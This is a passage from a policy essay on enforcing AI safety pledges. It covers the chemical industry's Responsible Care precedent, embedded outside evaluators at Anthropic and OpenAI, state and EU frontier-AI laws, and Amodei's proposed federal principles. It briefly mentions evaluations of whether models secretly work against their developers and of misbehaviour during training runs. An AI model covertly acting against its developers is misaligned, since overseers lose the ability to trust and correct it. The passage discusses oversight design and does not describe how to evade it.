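
Only a few organisations can do the most dangerous AI work, an important advantage that AI shares with recombinant DNA. These organisations also depend on advanced chips from a small number of firms, which could attach conditions to sales, as Cohen did with his DNA. But in 1974 almost nobody was making money from recombinant DNA, and Genentech, which helped turn it into an industry, didn't yet exist. The AI companies have shareholders and products, and each fears that a short pause could put it behind for good.

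The biologists' task was also narrower, because they could tell before an experiment began whether it involved a tumour virus. AI research is harder to sort in advance, so a moratorium modelled on the 1974 one would have to ban a recognisable activity, such as letting a new model run experiments on its successor without human review. It would also have to set a date for a meeting to decide what should replace the ban.

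A large and distinguished group of physicists refused to work on the programme, but others took the money, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that researchers could stop AI by refusing to work on it. Frontier AI researchers may be harder to replace than the physicists were in 1985, because most of the programme's work never depended on those who signed. If the fifty most experienced pretraining researchers at one company together refused to work on a project, they could probably delay it. But they would first have to trust one another to turn down the retention bonuses that Alex Turner worried about at Google, and a rival company could still go ahead.

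## Outside checks and legal force

A company has more reason to keep an expensive promise if outsiders are likely to notice a breach and can punish it. In 1989, American chemical companies launched a voluntary safety programme with no outside inspectors and no real punishment for members who ignored it. Economists have studied its effects for decades, so it is probably the best-measured precedent for the AI pledges.

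### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, trace the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme to a collapse in the industry's reputation. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the failures of careless ones. The main trade association, which had about 180 members, made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

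Members accepted six codes containing over 100 management practices, but the codes didn't set results that companies had to achieve. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much, and King and Lenox note that a scheme to save office paper might have been enough. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it hadn't expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible for the weak enforcement, because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

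Supporters hoped informal pressure would be enough, because the head of a lagging company might feel embarrassed in front of other chief executives, and members could teach one another cheaper ways to cut pollution. Sceptics feared that dirty companies would join to hide among the clean ones, and that members would adopt the codes on paper without following them.

King and Lenox tested this by comparing members with other chemical companies. They used data on about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). They weighted each plant's emissions by the toxicity of the chemicals, then compared the result with the level expected for a plant of that size in that sector. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the whole industry was getting cleaner at the time, mainly because of public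 pressure and more efficient production. A member could therefore report real progress every year even if its promise had no effect.

Members might have improved slowly because of the kind of company that joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to rule this out in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for outside pressures that made a parent company more likely to join but shouldn't otherwise have affected how much a particular plant polluted. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Membership may have protected careless companies from scrutiny, because outsiders could no longer tell from a company's public commitments whether it was careful.

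The same two economists got a much better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year. The results may differ because a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm other people. If so, a voluntary programme works best where companies already have a strong interest in keeping their promises. This is discouraging for pledges about extinction, because nearly all of the harm would fall on outsiders.

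### What outside certification added

The industry redesigned Responsible Care in 2002 and made certification by independent auditors mandatory from 2005. According to Quality Digest, some members had objected that management systems had not been shown to improve performance and that no company wanted another audit. Most members thought certification would help.

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared accidents at member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data on 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. It found no statistically significant effect of certification. Serious accidents are rare, so a small benefit could have gone undetected, but a sample of this size would probably have shown a dramatic reduction.

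The most likely reason for the disappointing result is that the auditors were checking a management system. A plant that has a procedure for reducing leaks can pass such an audit while leaking as much as before. The outside audits in the White House Accord have a similar weakness, since they test whether a company's controls work as the company intends.

The chemical industry's trade group, the American Chemistry Council, reports in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017. The report doesn't compare members with non-members, so readers can't tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

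Nuclear power companies set up an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with a stronger threat behind it. King and Lenox report that by 2000 the institute had twice shown its private assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute couldn't close a plant itself, but its members knew it could alert the regulator.

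### METR's team inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator should notice more than an auditor who visits once a year. Anthropic announced its first arrangement to embed evaluators with full access in *An update on independent evaluators*, posted on 15 October 2026. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

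Anthropic's staff may talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models are off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. The six are also kept separate from the rest of METR, so colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their findings.

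METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories they agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This is a sensible compromise because a company that hides something embarrassing by calling it a trade secret at least has to worry that the evaluator will object publicly.

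Anthropic did not offer these terms readily. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cited unnamed sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Three weeks earlier, Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish "without editorial control". Anthropic told reporters that the sources' account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and by 8 October its talks with some evaluators had progressed. Meanwhile, more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a letter setting out minimum conditions for evaluators, such as control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. The letter seems to have been well timed, but the talks were private, so its effect is unknown.

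METR has worked under much weaker terms this year. Participating companies couldn't block publication of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but any of them could withdraw without METR telling the public. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve a METR post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol before it appeared.

Other evaluators have less freedom at Anthropic than METR does. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest of the company's three tiers of access. Evaluators in that tier examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier, so one small nonprofit currently provides almost all of the scrutiny that fits Amodei's original description.

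Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams. He still thought the arrangement was better than nothing.

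A more important difference from banking is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic chose METR and, because the arrangement is voluntary, could presumably end it. METR says in *Featured Research* that it takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Without that access it could do little of this work. An evaluator in this position might soften its criticism to be invited back, even if nobody asks it to.

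METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack provides some evidence of this. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, said that they had edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they wrote and redacted the report, according to The Indian Express.

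### Four shorter engagements at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, but the agreements fall well short of the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised in September.

| Assessor | Subject | Reported length | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported | Covers one training run in its first phase |
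| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months | OpenAI chooses which staff the team may speak to |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not reported | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

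The agreement with Apollo has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will write two reports. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may say so. These terms would let readers see roughly where information is missing, but not what it is.

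Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also often approve individual team members. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the assessments because OpenAI arranged them voluntarily and chose credible partners. But he points out that none of the four is supposed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most serious omission for anyone who wants to know whether OpenAI keeps its promises. OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

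An evaluator also depends on employees who will speak frankly. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, apparently over how they shared information with outside collaborators. All three consider the new terms inadequate. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had asked colleagues why OpenAI was haggling with auditors over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more, and that "Nobody had a good answer". The three have a grievance against OpenAI, and outsiders can't judge whether the firings were fair. But the firings may make remaining employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

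In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would make such caution less of a problem. Whistleblower laws also help. Since January 2026, California has protected some employees of frontier companies who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of its AI safety law.

### When a company's own framework becomes law

A government can give a pledge legal force by requiring a company to publish a safety framework and punishing it for not following that framework, without writing a technical standard itself. California did this with SB 53. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements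 about whether they comply with the framework.

If Halden released its virus-capable model with filters that block 90% of dangerous answers while its framework still required 99%, the state's attorney general could take it to court. But SB 53 doesn't stop Halden from changing the figure first. Halden has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change, so it could lower the requirement, release the model the next day and publish its explanation weeks later.

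| Law | What it requires | What happens if a company weakens its framework |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | The company must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as California | Largely the same as California |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual outside audits from 2028 | An auditor who checks the company against its framework would use the weaker version |
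| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; companies that sign the code do this through a framework | The company must explain the change to the EU's AI Office, which can find the remaining safeguards inadequate |

The fines in the American laws are small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter Halden from an early release worth $200 million, but it might be deterred by bad publicity from a court case or by the fear that a jury would later treat the violation as evidence of carelessness.

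The first dispute over SB 53 also shows that legal force doesn't help much if a company can write a vague rule and then interpret it itself. In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, and that its framework's wording was ambiguous. California does not appear to have brought a case.

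A company may publish separate documents for the law and for the public. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a "Frontier Compliance Framework" for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The promises that reporters discuss are mostly in the policy, but the law applies most clearly to the compliance framework. Anthropic could therefore drop its pledge to pause from the policy without necessarily changing the framework.

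European law is stricter because it imposes the underlying duty itself. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include loss of control. Developers can show that they are doing this by following the voluntary code of practice of July 2025. Companies that sign it agree to define which risks they would accept and to send their frameworks, with any later changes, to the AI Office in Brussels. They still choose their own limits at first, but a company that weakened them could no longer assume that following its own framework was enough to meet its legal duty.

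Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act binds it anyway. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum fine for a single violation in California. It is too early to know how willing the Commission is to use this power, particularly against American companies.

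### Suing over a broken promise

Older laws against deception could also make it riskier for companies to break their promises. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to them. Suppose Halden advertises that outside experts test every model before release, and they don't. Somebody can prove that claim false, unlike a vague statement such as "We take safety seriously."

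The FTC has made companies pay for broken promises. In 2012, Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about privacy by accepting an order that governed its conduct. In 2019, after the FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion. This process turned a loose public promise into an enforceable one, but it took seven years and two investigations.

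Investors can sue if a company misled them about something that affected the value of its shares. They usually have to show that it did so knowingly or recklessly. People who bought shares in an initial public offering have an easier case, because a company is liable for material errors in its prospectus even if it made them honestly. Anthropic's descriptions of its safety work have therefore carried more legal weight since it sold shares to the public in November 2026. But Anthropic protected itself by repeatedly warning investors before the sale that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

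Investors who try this also face practical problems. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, some of BP's shareholders sued over its earlier statements about improving its safety procedures. The courts wouldn't let those who had bought shares before the spill sue as a group, because some might have bought them even knowing the true risk, and the proposed way of calculating losses couldn't separate those investors from the rest.

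No court or regulator appears to have held an AI company liable for breaking a promise about existential safety, though regulators have punished exaggerated claims about AI products. In 2024, for example, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. An AI company that sincerely makes a promise and later withdraws it is much harder to sue, since the promise wasn't false when the company made it. Deception law is therefore nearly useless against a company that openly rewrites its policy, and most useful against one that secretly ignores a policy it claims to follow.

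### Amodei's five principles for legislation

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law that would give someone other than the company the last word. Anthropic had previously supported transparency laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. In June it went further and called for compulsory outside tests and an agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei compared this to the inspection of aircraft. The November essay adds limits on speed. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the five principles:

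1. Companies must assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or testers it has authorised, must examine the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, internal use or training.
3. Companies must admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
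4. Companies must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can stop the training or use of a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security standards.

The fifth principle comes closest to a legal version of Anthropic's old promise to pause. If the agency sets the standards, the principle would also close the main loophole in the state laws, because a company couldn't pass by lowering its own requirement. Since every American competitor would face the same rule, a company could stop without losing its lead to a less careful American rival.

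Amodei also wants the federal law to let states pass stricter rules in most areas. Companies that complied with it could still be held liable if they failed to take reasonable care. Some proposals in Washington would override the state laws, and a weak federal law that did so could leave companies with fewer duties than they have now.

Critics who think the plan is too weak want the government to ban the most dangerous systems, not just inspect them. Representative Greg Casar responded the same night that "Laws are better" than blog posts, and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The plan does depend heavily on the agency's willingness to use its power to stop dangerous models. If it never did, it would be little better than a voluntary audit. But officials enforcing a ban would also have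 to decide when a model had become too powerful, and they would need much the same tests and inside access that Amodei proposes.

thezvi supports the principles but doubts that the first two would have much force as written. The major laboratories already test their models, he says, and a company that wanted to could write a risk report that met the requirements and revealed little. The best protection is probably to combine the principles, so that embedded evaluators can compare a report with what they have seen inside the company and tell an agency that has the power to act.

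Other critics see the plan as regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, argues that the leading laboratories would end up writing the rules and keeping newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic's June proposal addresses part of this concern by covering only developers that used more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would exempt a start-up like Argil, but the rules would still apply to a company just becoming large enough to challenge Anthropic, and that company would have less experience of dealing with regulators.

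The waiting period could work against the leaders, however. If it applied only to models that advanced the frontier, the company in front would have to wait up to three months while its rivals kept working. A market leader trying to shut out competitors would have little reason to request that rule, and more reason to request inspections and audits.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A government could use that power to punish a company it disliked, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic after the company refused the military's terms makes that easy to imagine. Amodei wants officials to follow clear procedures when they block a model. Congress would have to decide what those procedures are, who could appeal and how quickly a court would hear the case.
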